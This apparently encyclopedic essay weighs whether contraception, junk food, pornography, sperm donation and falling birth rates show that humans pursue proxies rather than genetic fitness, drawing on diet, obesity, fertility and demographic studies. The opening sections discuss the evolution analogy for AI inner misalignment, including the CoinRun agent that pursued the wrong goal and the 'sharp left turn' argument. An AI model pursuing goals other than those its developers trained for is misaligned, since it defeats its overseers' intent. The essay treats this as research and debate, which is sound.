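# Contraception, junk food, pornography and falling birth rates as evidence that humans do not pursue genetic fitness

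## What is claimed, and how to measure fitness

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when its carriers leave more offspring than the rest of the population. It shaped human appetites as well as bodies. Yet people use contraception, eat food that harms their health, watch pornography, and in much of the world now have far fewer children than they could raise. Biologists and demographers have studied these facts for their own sake. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite them as a real case of a selection process producing minds that pursue something other than what the process selected for.

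The argument has three steps. First, selection favoured fitness in our ancestors. Second, humans nevertheless pursue other things, such as sex, sweet food and status, which used to correlate with fitness. Third, an AI system trained towards one goal may therefore end up pursuing another. The first two steps are biological claims that evidence can largely settle. The third is an inference by analogy, which can fail even if the biology is right.

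### The terms

*Fitness* means how well a gene or its carriers leave copies in later generations, relative to the alternatives in the population. Suppose a moth lays 300 eggs and three of the young survive to breed. Whether its genes are becoming more common depends on how many breeding offspring other types leave. If moths of a rival type leave four each, the type that leaves three falls from half of the population to about 12 per cent in seven generations, even though its own numbers grow the whole time.

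*Inclusive genetic fitness* includes both a person's own offspring and their effect on the reproduction of relatives who share the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the idea in 1964. By his rule, a gene for helping a relative spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, *c* is the number the helper gives up, and *r* is the relatedness between them, which is one half for full siblings. A woman who forgoes one child so that her sister can raise three more increases her inclusive fitness, since half of three is more than one. A childless person therefore does not necessarily have a fitness of zero. Relatedness depends on the genetic variation within a breeding population, so a sister has an even chance of carrying any variant that sets you apart from other people. It is not the percentage of DNA in common, which is high even between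 species. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of our genes.

A *proxy* is something an organism wants or does that was correlated with fitness in the past but is not fitness itself. When a new environment ends that correlation, so that an evolved trait no longer helps fitness as it once did, biologists call this *evolutionary mismatch*.

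AI researchers use the term *inner misalignment* for when a system produced by selection or training pursues a goal other than the one the process rewarded. The standard machine example is a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin that they always placed at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random spots, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked the coin up. As *IABIED Book Review* (2026) explains, heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level had earned the same reward in training, so the training could not favour one goal over the other. The human case has the same structure if wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour among our ancestors.

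### Where the argument came from

Evolutionary psychologists made the central point before anyone applied it to AI. Earlier biologists often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness, and the models predicted a good deal about foraging and mating, but few of those biologists thought that animals had any concept of fitness. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, rejected fitness maximisation as an account of how animals and people decide. In their view, organisms execute adaptations. A person has mechanisms for choosing food, judging partners and looking after kin. Each mechanism responds to something that used to predict reproductive success, and it keeps operating whether or not it still contributes to that success.

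Yudkowsky's 2007 essays brought this idea to readers interested in AI. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he asks why selection did not produce a creature that cares only about fitness. Such a creature would eat because it knew it had to eat to reproduce. It would give up sweets once they harmed it, and it would have no use for birth control. His answer is that brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. No early animal could foresee that fat eaten in autumn would help it survive winter and mate in spring, so selection favoured brains to which fat tastes good. The reward comes soon after the behaviour but is only distantly linked to offspring. When our ancestors did begin to plan, they planned how to get the rewards their brains already responded to. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit desire for fitness would have required redesigning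 the brain all at once, and selection works by small changes.

Yudkowsky adds that nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. But the lack of the concept does not fully explain why people don't pursue fitness. People have always been able to think about having many grandchildren, which is a close proxy for fitness, and selection did not make that their main desire either.

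In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Two of them draw on human evolution. The first is that even very hard training on an exact and simple objective need not produce a mind that pursues that objective. The second is that people kept reproducing when they took up farming, but much later a great deal of technology, including contraception, arrived in one burst, far too quickly for natural selection to respond. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related argument called the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities may carry over to new circumstances while its good behaviour does not. He compared this to people becoming clever enough to understand fitness and inventing condoms.

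The two men made the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares AI to human evolution through a story about two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. One expects creatures selected for reproduction to care only about reproduction, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to conceive. The other correctly expects a jumble of drives that merely correlate with reproduction. *IABIED Book Review* summarizes the evidence for the second prediction as the fact that people who understand fitness perfectly well still eat sucralose, a sweetener without calories, and have sex with contraception. Soares also began with the comparison to evolution when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him why helpful chatbots should not give us hope.

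### Claims that run together

Soares has complained that people who dispute the human case often merge a modest claim with a bolder one. The modest claim, which he supports with thought experiments, is that people do not literally maximise fitness and regularly trade it against other things. In one, you are offered the chance to replace your pleasure in beautiful scenery with a dull mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. The offer also exactly offsets any resulting loss of attractiveness to partners. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept at once. In another, you could die now and have your atoms rebuilt into a machine devoted to spreading your genes. Hardly anyone would call that the best offer of their life. Parents would also presumably still love their children if the children somehow ceased to have genomes.

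These cases are persuasive evidence about what people value, even without birth statistics. They don't show how much fitness people lose by valuing things other than fitness.

Soares makes a bolder claim about AI, that if a machine's objectives included goodness only in the way that our values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He acknowledges that many people want children and love them dearly, so human values contain something fairly close to fitness. He thinks this gives little comfort, because the more power an agent has to get what it wants, the more the best way of getting it differs from the best way of serving a similar goal. Small families can illustrate that divergence, but we cannot infer from them how far a machine's goals would be from goodness to begin with, or how much damage a given gap would do.

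Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the evolutionary argument. On the weak reading, a drive that exists because it once raised fitness keeps operating when it no longer does so, and behaviour may therefore stray from what selection favoured by some unknown amount. Sotala accepts this. The strong reading holds that human behaviour has lost all connection with what selection favoured, and that a trained AI should by default depart from its training goal until the goal is unrecognisable. Sotala rejects this because most people still want children and work hard to keep them alive. He cites a 2022 survey in which 78 per cent of respondents either had children or wanted them. He also doubts that limiting family size is new, since foragers did it without modern contraception.

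The commenter leogao replied that the argument needs only the weak reading. He said that some drives are so abstract that they prescribe hardly any particular action, and gave the example of eradicating smallpox, which was unlike anything people had done before. An observer might have thought that a new drive to abolish diseases had suddenly appeared, when people were acting on old motives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death in a new way. An AI with abstract drives could likewise begin to do things it had never done in training without any change in those drives. Sotala answered that people of any earlier age would have understood the wish to end a disease and might well have cheered. If an AI's motives carried over as recognisably as that, he thought, we would generally be happy with the result.

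Much of this exchange depends on whether one compares human motives, human actions, or the number of gene copies that result from those actions. Over the last ten thousand years, motives seem to have stayed very stable, while actions seem to have changed greatly. The examples of contraception and small families are supposed to bear on the number of gene copies, so assessing them requires the right measure of fitness.

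### Counting people or counting shares

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), draws the opposite of the usual conclusion. He measures fitness by the number of copies of the genes that define humans. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans at more than 10,000, which he ranks close to the highest score on record. Because he judges by this score alone, he thinks it does not matter that many individuals fail to reproduce or that people like condoms. He also argues that if intelligence had broken the link with reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of species that became too intelligent to breed, and archaeologists have found none.

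His critics object to the score because, they say, selection promotes genes that increase their *relative frequency*, meaning their share of all the copies in the breeding population. The two measures can give completely different results. In one example, couples in a population leave four surviving children on average, so the population doubles every generation. One lineage of 1,000 people within it marry among themselves and leave two surviving children per couple.

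| Generation | People in the lineage | Whole population | Lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 32,000,000 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The lineage stays the same size, but its share of the population halves every generation. In general, the share after *n* generations is the starting share multiplied by (*w*/*W*)ⁿ, where *w* is the factor by which the lineage grows in a generation and *W* is the factor for the whole population. Here *w* is 1 and *W* is 2. If the same lineage were in a population whose couples left one and a half surviving children on average, *W* would be 0.75 and the lineage's share would rise by a third each generation, so how well a couple with two children does depends on how many children other couples leave.

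The timing of births also affects fitness, as one commenter on Cannell's essay notes about people who put off having children. Suppose couples in two lineages have equally large families in a growing population, but one lineage doubles every 25 years and the other every 30. After 150 years, the first will have grown 64-fold and the second only 32-fold.

Selection favors genes that increase their share of the population, even when this harms the species. A commenter called TekhneMakre illustrates this with two genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A makes all members of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects, slightly reducing its carriers' reproduction while increasing everyone's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that non-carriers of A leave 2.0 surviving children per couple when A is rare and 1.6 when it is nearly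 universal, and that carriers always leave a tenth more. Carriers then leave 2.2 at the start and 1.76 at the end, always more than non-carriers, so A spreads until the species is shrinking. B disappears, although the species would have been larger with it.

Another commenter thought that such cases count against relative frequency as a measure of fitness. A gene that cut a species from a million individuals to ten but was carried by every survivor would have a perfect relative frequency, yet this would commonly be understood as an evolutionary failure. Cannell answered the two-gene case by saying that species and local groups also compete, and that organisms have evolved defences against genetic elements that copy themselves at the body's expense, so selection does act against some genes like A. He maintained that humans are, in any case, a success by every reasonable measure. TekhneMakre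 replied that the vast majority of selection takes place among genes within a population. He also objected to inferring a search's aim from its most striking result, because whatever happened would then count as the aim and no outcome could be found misaligned. The two sides restated their positions in a follow-up dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), one measuring fitness by the number of copies made and the other by relative frequency.

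The critics' measure, a gene's share of the gene pool, is the better one for judging whether humans pursue fitness. Changes in the gene pool are changes in shares, and once a species has filled its habitat, a gene can become more numerous only if others become less so. TekhneMakre accepts that selection comes closer to favouring absolute numbers while a population still has room to grow. Cannell's count is good evidence against a different idea, that intelligence quickly drives a species to extinction. It is weak evidence about motives, because humans could become numerous through farming and medicine while hardly any of them cared how many copies of their genes existed.

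Because fitness is relative, the evidence is also harder to collect than the popular version of the argument suggests. If every couple in a country went from six surviving children to two, that change by itself would leave every gene's share the same. A falling national birth rate therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone in particular has lost fitness. Critics in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* make the more exact complaint that people fail to maximise their genes' share "given the opportunities available to them". Testing this requires comparing what a person does with what the same person could have done. A couple who could raise four healthy children but stop at one leave their genes with a smaller share than they could have had, whatever their neighbours do, unless the smaller family makes up the difference through more grandchildren or help to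 kin.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala has a further objection, which applies whichever way one counts. He thinks it is a mistake to say that selection optimised humans for fitness at all, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the thing selected. He imagines a breeder who wants moths with pale wings. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each breeding moth contributes 100 sex cells. The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. Sotala says it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimising for fitness, because he wanted pale moths and the two numbers measure how strongly he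 selected for them. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting. The favoured trait can also change, as it did in England when soot made dark moths harder to see and cleaner air later favoured pale ones. Sotala concludes that selection gave humans a changing list of traits, such as care for offspring and sexual jealousy, and that humans still have them.

According to leogao, this argument goes wrong when it moves from the breeder to the birds, because cause and effect run in opposite directions in the two cases. A breeder picks a colour, for any reason he likes, and then arranges who reproduces to get it. In the wild the surroundings come first, and a colour spreads because moths of that colour survive and reproduce better there. The favoured colour alternates between pale and dark, but it is always favoured because it helps moths survive and reproduce. He compares this to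 AlphaGo, the program that learned the board game Go by playing. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training stops working once the opponents learn to counter it, but the program is rewarded for winning throughout.

The reply correctly describes selection, since reproduction is what the favoured traits have in common. But Sotala is right about the signals that individuals received. AlphaGo got a signal for winning after every game, while human ancestors got pleasure, pain and other such signals, but none for fitness itself. It is therefore not very surprising that they never developed a desire for fitness. The lack of a fitness signal weakens the comparison with any machine whose developers can reward the intended result directly, but it doesn't weaken the claim that humans pursue proxies.

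### What the step to AI needs

The main objection to the third step is that developers choose what they train for and adjust it as they go. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano therefore thinks animal breeding is a better comparison. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the breeding might fail in humans with abilities far beyond today's. The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, added that evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can test a system in many surroundings, including some chosen to make it fail, and can partly inspect its workings. Critics in 2026 pointed to dogs, which breeders made far safer around people than wolves.

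Defenders of the book answer that its argument rests only partly on evolution. They read the comparison as showing that the link between training and the resulting wants is complicated. The book separately argues that some of the complications are hard to spot or fix, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the situation would be different if the faults were visible and easy to fix. One MIRI employee also doubts that breeding is so reassuring, since breeders control only the traits they check, and bulldogs ended up with breathing problems that nobody wanted. Human evolution can show that a selection process sometimes produces minds with goals other than the one it selected for. How often careful training would do the same depends on the book's additional premises, which need evidence from AI systems.

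## Testing junk food, pornography and contraception one by one

In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people do not strive to spread their genes. As evidence, he notes that they use contraception, take vows of celibacy, watch pornography when they could be looking for a mate, put off having children to get promoted, and "eat themselves into an early grave".

The list is hard to dispute as evidence about motives, but showing that an old drive now reduces people's fitness requires three more things. The drive must have helped our ancestors leave descendants. Something in the modern environment must now trigger or satisfy it in a new way. And people who follow it must leave fewer descendants than they would have left by doing something else available to them. Enjoying something new is not enough. People enjoy films, for example, but watching them rarely reduces the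 number of descendants they leave.

### Junk food

A *superstimulus*, which biologists usually call a "supernormal stimulus", is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one does. In classic experiments, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen offered nesting oystercatchers a normal-sized egg and much larger dummies, and the birds usually tried to sit on the largest. Preferring bigger eggs did no harm when every egg within reach was real, so there was no selection against preferring an impossible size. A bird that left its clutch for a giant dummy would lose its chicks, so this is a clear case of an evolved drive reducing fitness.

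Pinker explains the appeal of junk food in the same way. When food shortages were a constant risk, nobody could obtain too much sweet, salty and fatty food, so our ancestors evolved no firm limit on how much of it they wanted.

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019) provides some of the best evidence that modern food makes people overeat. The researchers kept 20 adults on a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made mostly from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, served about twice as much as anyone needed, and told people to eat as much or as little as they liked. People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed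 menu and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed menu.

People rated the two menus about equally pleasant and ate about the same amount of sugar on both, so a craving for exaggerated flavours, the explanation that fits the giant egg, may not be the main reason they ate more on the processed menu. Hall and colleagues point to other differences. People ate the processed meals faster, and the solid food in them had about 85 per cent more calories per gram. The processed menu also contained slightly less protein, and people may have kept eating until they had their usual amount of protein, which could account for at most half of the extra calories. Our control of appetite does still seem to work badly with modern food.

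It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* warns against predicting long-term weight gain from the short hospital trial. In a later trial, reviewed in *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, 55 overweight or obese people ate each kind of diet for eight weeks. Both diets followed British healthy-eating guidelines, and participants lost about 2 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food.

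Extra weight matters to this argument only if it leads people to have fewer children. Three large studies help estimate the size of the effect. *The Influence of Health in Early Adulthood on Male Fertility* (Barclay and Kolk, 2019) linked the military medical records of 405,427 Swedish men to the children they had by 2012, when the youngest men were about 40. *Lower fertility associated with obesity and underweight* (2008) followed 12,073 young Americans for more than twenty years. *Early Life BMI Trajectories and Associations With Childbirth and Infertility Among Women* (Pedersen, Aarestrup and colleagues, 2026) followed 60,864 Danish women whom school clinicians had weighed as children.

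| Group | Age when weighed | Obese people compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish men | 17–20 | 1.16 children on average, against 1.64–1.77 at normal weight |
| American men | 17–24 | 25% less likely to have a first child by age 47 |
| American women | 17–24 | 31% less likely to have a first child by age 47 |
| Danish women | 6–15 | No clear difference in first births before 25; a rate 42% lower at ages 30–34 |

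The effect may be somewhat larger for women. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2022) also reported that, in the United States, early obesity raises the chance of lifelong childlessness more for women than for men. In Sweden, men who were only slightly overweight averaged 1.62 children, almost as many as men of normal weight, while the thinnest men averaged 1.34.

These are correlations, and a poor or troubled childhood could lead both to obesity and to having fewer children. Barclay and Kolk dealt with much of this problem by comparing brothers. Obese men had 0.84 fewer children than brothers of normal weight, a larger gap than in the population as a whole. Obese men were less likely to find a partner, which explains part of the gap. Among men who had married, it was only about 0.3 children. A Finnish study, *An optimal growth pattern during pregnancy and early childhood*,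 found that the link between boys' weight at 14 and their later number of children disappeared once the researchers took marital status into account.

The evidence on biological infertility is mixed. Pedersen and colleagues found no more infertility diagnoses among women who had been obese as children, although women are diagnosed only if they seek help. Among Finnish women who had tried to conceive, *BMI in childhood and adolescence is associated with impaired reproductive function* found more infertility in those who had been obese as teenagers. In *Associations between health behaviours, fertility and reproductive outcomes*, Wootton, Lawn and colleagues (2023) used genetic variants that raise body weight as a kind of natural experiment, since neither people's choices nor their upbringing can change the genes they inherit. Their results suggest that higher weight makes couples take longer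 to conceive. But the sample included only couples expecting a child, so the study cannot show whether weight leaves more people childless.

Obesity in youth therefore probably reduces the number of children people have, by something like 30 per cent among the Swedish men. It is less certain that modern food leads to fewer descendants, because the food trials lasted only weeks and none of the long studies assigned anyone a diet. The reduction also occurs mainly in people who become obese before or during their reproductive years. Someone who overeats from the age of 50 may well die early, as Pinker describes, but will usually have finished having children. The main loss of genetic fitness would come from having less time to help the grandchildren.

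#### The case of sucralose

The food example in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is sucralose, which tastes sweet but lacks the energy that once made sweet things worth wanting. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that if we imagine selection as having a goal, the goal was reproduction, not energy. In a society with plenty of food, a sweet tooth can lead to obesity, which harms fertility. On this view, sucralose helps correct the problem and brings people closer to what selection favoured. The review adds that eating sweetener isn't keeping anyone from getting enough food or reproducing.

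The objection is right that sucralose is a poor example of lost fitness. If diet drinks keep some young people from becoming obese, they may slightly raise the number of children those people have. But this does not show that people want fitness. People choose diet drinks because they like sweetness and would rather not gain weight, and they would presumably do the same if the drinks had no effect on their fertility. Sucralose thus shows people seeking sweetness without the nutrition that once explained the desire for it, in a case where doing so happens to cause little harm.

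### Pornography

According to Pinker, before photography the image of an attractive person could only come from light reflecting off a real one, so it made sense to respond to such images. Pornography is a good example of a new stimulus triggering an old drive, because it produces the same response with no possible mate present.

Pinker gives no evidence that people who watch pornography have fewer children as a result, and a simple correlation would not show it. People without partners may watch more because they are alone. Unhappy couples may watch more and also separate more. Religious people may watch less, or admit to less, and often have larger families for other reasons. Following the same people for years helps to show whether the viewing or the break-up came first, but a failing relationship can still cause both. A better method would be to compare births in places that got fast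 internet at different times for technical reasons. But fast internet also brought games, dating sites and information about birth control, so any change in births might not be due to pornography.

Pornography's effect on fitness also depends on what it replaces. If it replaces an hour of television, it does not reduce fitness. Even if it replaces sex within a couple, the effect on births may be small, because a couple who plan to have two children can conceive both with far less sex than most couples have. A large loss would more likely come from people who never looked for a partner because pornography had reduced their desire for one. Anyone who cites pornography as a case of lost fitness needs an estimate of how many such people there are.

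### Contraception

The standard account of contraception comes from evolutionary psychology. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the journalist Robert Wright's version. According to Wright, selection got people to reproduce mainly by giving them a love of sex and then a love of the babies who arrived nine months later, rather than an overwhelming conscious desire for children. This worked until contraception let people have sex without having babies.

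Caplan doubts that people lack a desire for children. He says that most women, and even a majority of men, admit to some degree of "baby fever", and points out that in Genesis God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars. One of his readers asked why, then, so many people use contraception as soon as they can get it. A real desire for children can still have a limit, so someone who wants two may use contraception after having them. When sex regularly led to pregnancy and many children died young, there may have been little selection for a desire that continued past two.

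In a related objection to the standard account, Sotala separates the desires to have sex, to have children, and to look after children. The desire for sex was never enough on its own to pass on genes, since a human infant dies if nobody cares for it. Parents also didn't need modern contraceptives to limit their families. Sotala cites anthropologists' reports of infanticide among South American peoples. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed each family three children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, where women commonly had several short affairs before settling into a stable relationship, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide.

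He connects these practices to the burden of raising children. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed their children until well into their teens, so they have smaller families than neighbouring farmers, whose children start to work early. He thinks people have always weighed having children against other things, and that modern families are small because people are still doing this in new conditions. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is making modern people behave more like foragers again.

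This is good evidence that contraception did not suddenly break a simple link between sex and descendants, but weaker evidence that small modern families do not reduce fitness. Infanticide could have increased the number of descendants a woman left. A forager mother who cannot carry two infants may raise more surviving children by killing one, and an Ayoreo woman without a settled partner may have had little chance of keeping a baby alive. But a well-off couple today who stop at one child could usually keep several more alive.

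leogao's reply rests on that difference. He agrees that people still have roughly the drives that selection gave them, and that wanting sex is only one of the drives that lead to children. He claims that these drives used to produce enough surviving children and now produce fewer, because the environment has changed. He also notes that taboos restrained infanticide in the past. His claim is the weak reading of the evolutionary argument. Sotala accepts this reading, though he observes that birth rates have been falling for only a short time.

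The history of birth rates supports Sotala on one point, that people did not need modern contraceptives to have small families. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, and those of much of western Europe in the late nineteenth. By the 1930s England, Sweden and Germany had total fertility rates of about two or lower. (The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at the current birth rates for each age.) The contraceptive pill did not go on sale until 1960. Corker, Biddlecom and colleagues (2024), in *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence*, note that people had long used withdrawal, the rhythm method and early condoms, and that abortion also contributed to falling fertility. Contraception can even spread after births fall. They write that researchers widely agree fertility does not fall unless people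 want smaller families.

A large experiment in rural Burkina Faso suggests that modern contraceptives are not sufficient either. Women there had 4.8 children on average, and many governments and donors believed that the cost of contraception was a major reason. Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, tested this among 14,545 households. They chose 50 health centres at random and gave women in nearby villages vouchers that made contraception free for three years. Women near 50 other centres got a discount of only 10 per cent. The full price was a serious expense, since an implant cost about five dollars to insert and half of the rural population lived on 250 dollars a year or less.

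Free contraception made no detectable difference to births. About 62 per cent of women had a baby during the three years, and the results rule out a reduction of more than 4.1 percentage points. Women with free vouchers were more likely to redeem them, but most of those who did would have used contraception anyway. The researchers also told some families how far child mortality had fallen. In other villages, they organised debates about family size or showed a film of such debates. Neither approach lowered births, even when combined with free contraception. The most likely explanation is that women wanted more children. On average, they said they wanted six, which was more than they had at the start of the study.

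Dupas and colleagues cite two other programmes that reduced births. One in Matlab, Bangladesh, lowered lifetime fertility by 14 to 23 per cent, and one in Navrongo, Ghana, lowered fertility by 15 per cent. Both evaluations have methodological problems, and both programmes combined contraceptives with education and counselling, which may have changed how many children people wanted. A programme in Malawi cut the birth rate among women who had recently had a baby from 9 to 5 per cent over two years, but some of those women may only have delayed their next child. A project in Ethiopia offered contraceptives on credit without such counselling, and researchers found no significant effect.

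The Burkina Faso trial tested only the effect of contraception's price, since women in the comparison group could still buy it. If contraceptives disappeared from a rich country tomorrow, births would very probably rise. Contraception helps people who want few children to have few, but makes much less difference to people who want six. The standard account is right that contraception made sex less likely to lead to conception, but people choose to stop at one or two children by weighing children against money, time, status and what they can give each child. Any loss of fitness therefore comes from having a small family, whichever method a couple uses, and there is a loss only if the smaller family also leaves fewer descendants in later generations.

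### Sperm donation

Some people who make the evolutionary argument prefer the example of sperm donation because it has fewer complications. A donor can have biological children whom other people carry, feed and educate, and each child inherits half of his genes, just as one he raised himself would. If a father of two donates and ten more children result, he has twelve, six times as many as before, in return for some tests and a number of clinic visits. He doesn't have to choose between having more children and caring well for each one, because other people raise the additional ten.

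A man who cared only about fitness would pay clinics to take his sperm. In the United States, sperm banks pay the donors instead, and hardly any men seek out the chance. The exceptions include a few serial donors who have fathered hundreds of children each. Pinker also mentions a fertility doctor who secretly used his own semen on patients, and the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel prizewinners. He calls them "weirdos", which is a sign of how rare the motive is.

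Sperm donation meets the conditions unusually well. Nothing in a clinic's collection room triggers the drives that made men fathers, such as wanting sex and a family, and our ancestors had no such clinics. The example's weakness is that donating could give one man many more children but could add little to the average for all men, because only so many women want donor sperm. In a hypothetical country with ten million men and ten thousand donor-conceived births a year, there is one such birth a year for every thousand men. If every man applied, that average would stay the same and clinics would turn nearly all of them away. Clinics already reject many applicants, and many countries limit how much they can use one donor. Britain's limit is ten families.

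So the lack of interest in sperm banks is strong evidence about what men want, but it cannot account for much lost fitness across a whole population. This evidence also applies only to men. Donating eggs takes weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation, and yields perhaps a dozen eggs at a time, so a woman who declines avoids much more trouble than a man does and gives up fewer potential children.

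## Checking whether small families leave fewer descendants

Nearly every population has moved, or is moving, from large families to small ones. If small families reduce fitness, the loss is far more widespread than any fitness men lose by ignoring sperm banks. The change is part of the *demographic transition*, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, and the population grows quickly before birth rates fall.

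The world's total fertility rate fell from about 5 in the 1960s to 2.2 in 2024, according to Università Cattolica's (2025) summary of United Nations figures. *Replacement level*, the rate that keeps a population constant without migration, is about 2.1 where few children die. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* reports that 131 of 237 countries and areas were below 2.1 in 2024, and that 68 per cent of the world's people lived in them. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that world fertility is probably now below replacement level, which they put nearer 2.2 globally because more children die in poor countries. In the UN's central projection, this happens two decades later (bne IntelliNews, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026).

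Some national fertility rates are far lower. Singapore's fell from 0.97 to 0.87 in 2025, according to the Russian news site APN (2026), and GeoRank's *Birth rate* gives 0.72 for South Korea. If a country's rate stayed at 0.87, each generation would be about two fifths the size of the one before.

The fall in birth rates has also become steeper. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* (Itao, 2026) compares life expectancy with yearly births per 1,000 people in 237 countries and territories from 1800 to 2020. Until about 1950, in countries where births were falling, the product of the two stayed near 1,300 and populations grew by about 1 per cent a year. Since then, births have mostly fallen faster as life expectancy has risen. When life expectancy rises from 70 to 80, the older pattern implies a drop from about 19 births per 1,000 people to 16, and the newer one a drop from about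 21 to 12.

### Why the largest brood may not leave the most survivors

If children's prospects didn't depend on the size of their family, counting births would show whether small families leave fewer descendants. In the 1940s the ornithologist David Lack argued that young birds' prospects do depend on brood size. On his theory, selection favours the clutch size that leaves the most survivors, which may be smaller than the largest clutch a bird could lay. To use invented numbers, if three chicks survived from a brood of five but only two from a brood of eight, because each got less food, the parents of the smaller brood would be fitter.

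Lack tested the idea by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. Well-fed parents may lay more eggs and also raise healthier chicks, which would hide the disadvantages of a large brood. Moving the chicks makes brood size independent of the parents' condition. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (2016) that later experiments of this kind had mixed results. In some species the natural clutch size did best, while in others enlarged broods left more survivors. Kestrels given enlarged broods raised more young that year but were less likely to live to breed again, so they raised fewer over their lifetimes.

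The *quantity–quality trade-off* is the idea that having more children leaves less for each, so having fewer may lead to more descendants. The number of grandchildren a parent has equals the number of children multiplied by the average number that each of them has. An extra child therefore reduces the number of grandchildren only if it lowers its siblings' combined number of children by more than the number it has itself. Children in large families can do somewhat worse, and their parents can still have more grandchildren.

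### Strategy, mismatch or imitation

Evolutionary researchers have offered three main explanations for small modern families. The adaptive explanation is that parents with few children can give each one more education and property, and that these advantages eventually lead to more descendants. If this is right, some intermediate family size should leave the most grandchildren or great-grandchildren, and people who stop at two may be close to it.

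The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan explained small families as a mismatch between evolved motives and modern conditions. Our ancestors' wealth and status helped their children survive and find mates, so selection favoured people who sought status and invested heavily in their children. Modern labour markets reward many years of schooling, so parents can now spend almost without limit on a child's prospects. But nearly all children now survive, and few adults are too poor to have children. Kaplan's account therefore predicts that having a small family makes descendants better educated and richer but does not increase their number.

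There is good evidence that parents face this choice. Mace (2014) reports in *When not to have another baby* that in Britain, where schools and healthcare are free, children with many siblings still get less of their parents' time, do worse in exams and are shorter. Low (2024) reports in *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography* that in Thailand, where birth rates fell without prior industrialisation, parents discussed how many children they could afford to put through secondary school.

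In the cultural account, people learn from one another. If they copy people with prestige, and teachers and officials have small families, small families can become the norm even among people who would gain nothing from them. Such a norm can spread much faster than a gene because one admired person can influence hundreds of people who are not their children. This account predicts that people's family size will follow that of the people around them, even when their own costs of raising children are different. It allows small families to reduce genetic fitness but does not require it.

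### Status without more children

Kaplan's account assumes that status used to bring more children, and it did for men in most traditional societies that researchers have studied. In 1986 Daniel Vining argued that people of high status in modern societies had no more children than others and often had fewer. He called this "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection.

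Daniel Pérusse replied in 1993 with data on the sex lives of several hundred men in Quebec. He used how often they had sex, and with how many partners, to estimate how many conceptions each man would have caused without contraception. Men of higher status had higher estimates, particularly among the unmarried, but did not have more children. Pérusse concluded that status still brought men more sex, as it had among our ancestors, but that contraception and monogamy now kept this from producing more children.

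Pérusse's data are useful evidence that the old motives persist. They don't show how much fitness anyone loses, because they measure potential conceptions rather than descendants. In *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) argue more generally that researchers who call modern behaviour a maladaptive mismatch must measure births and, if possible, later generations.

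Low instead objects that both Vining and Pérusse compared people whose circumstances differed too much for the comparison to reveal much about evolution. Within a single country, richer families sometimes have more children than poorer ones, so the pattern Vining described is not universal. Even where it holds, it does not show whether the smaller families of high-status people eventually have as many descendants as larger families.

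### Four generations in Sweden

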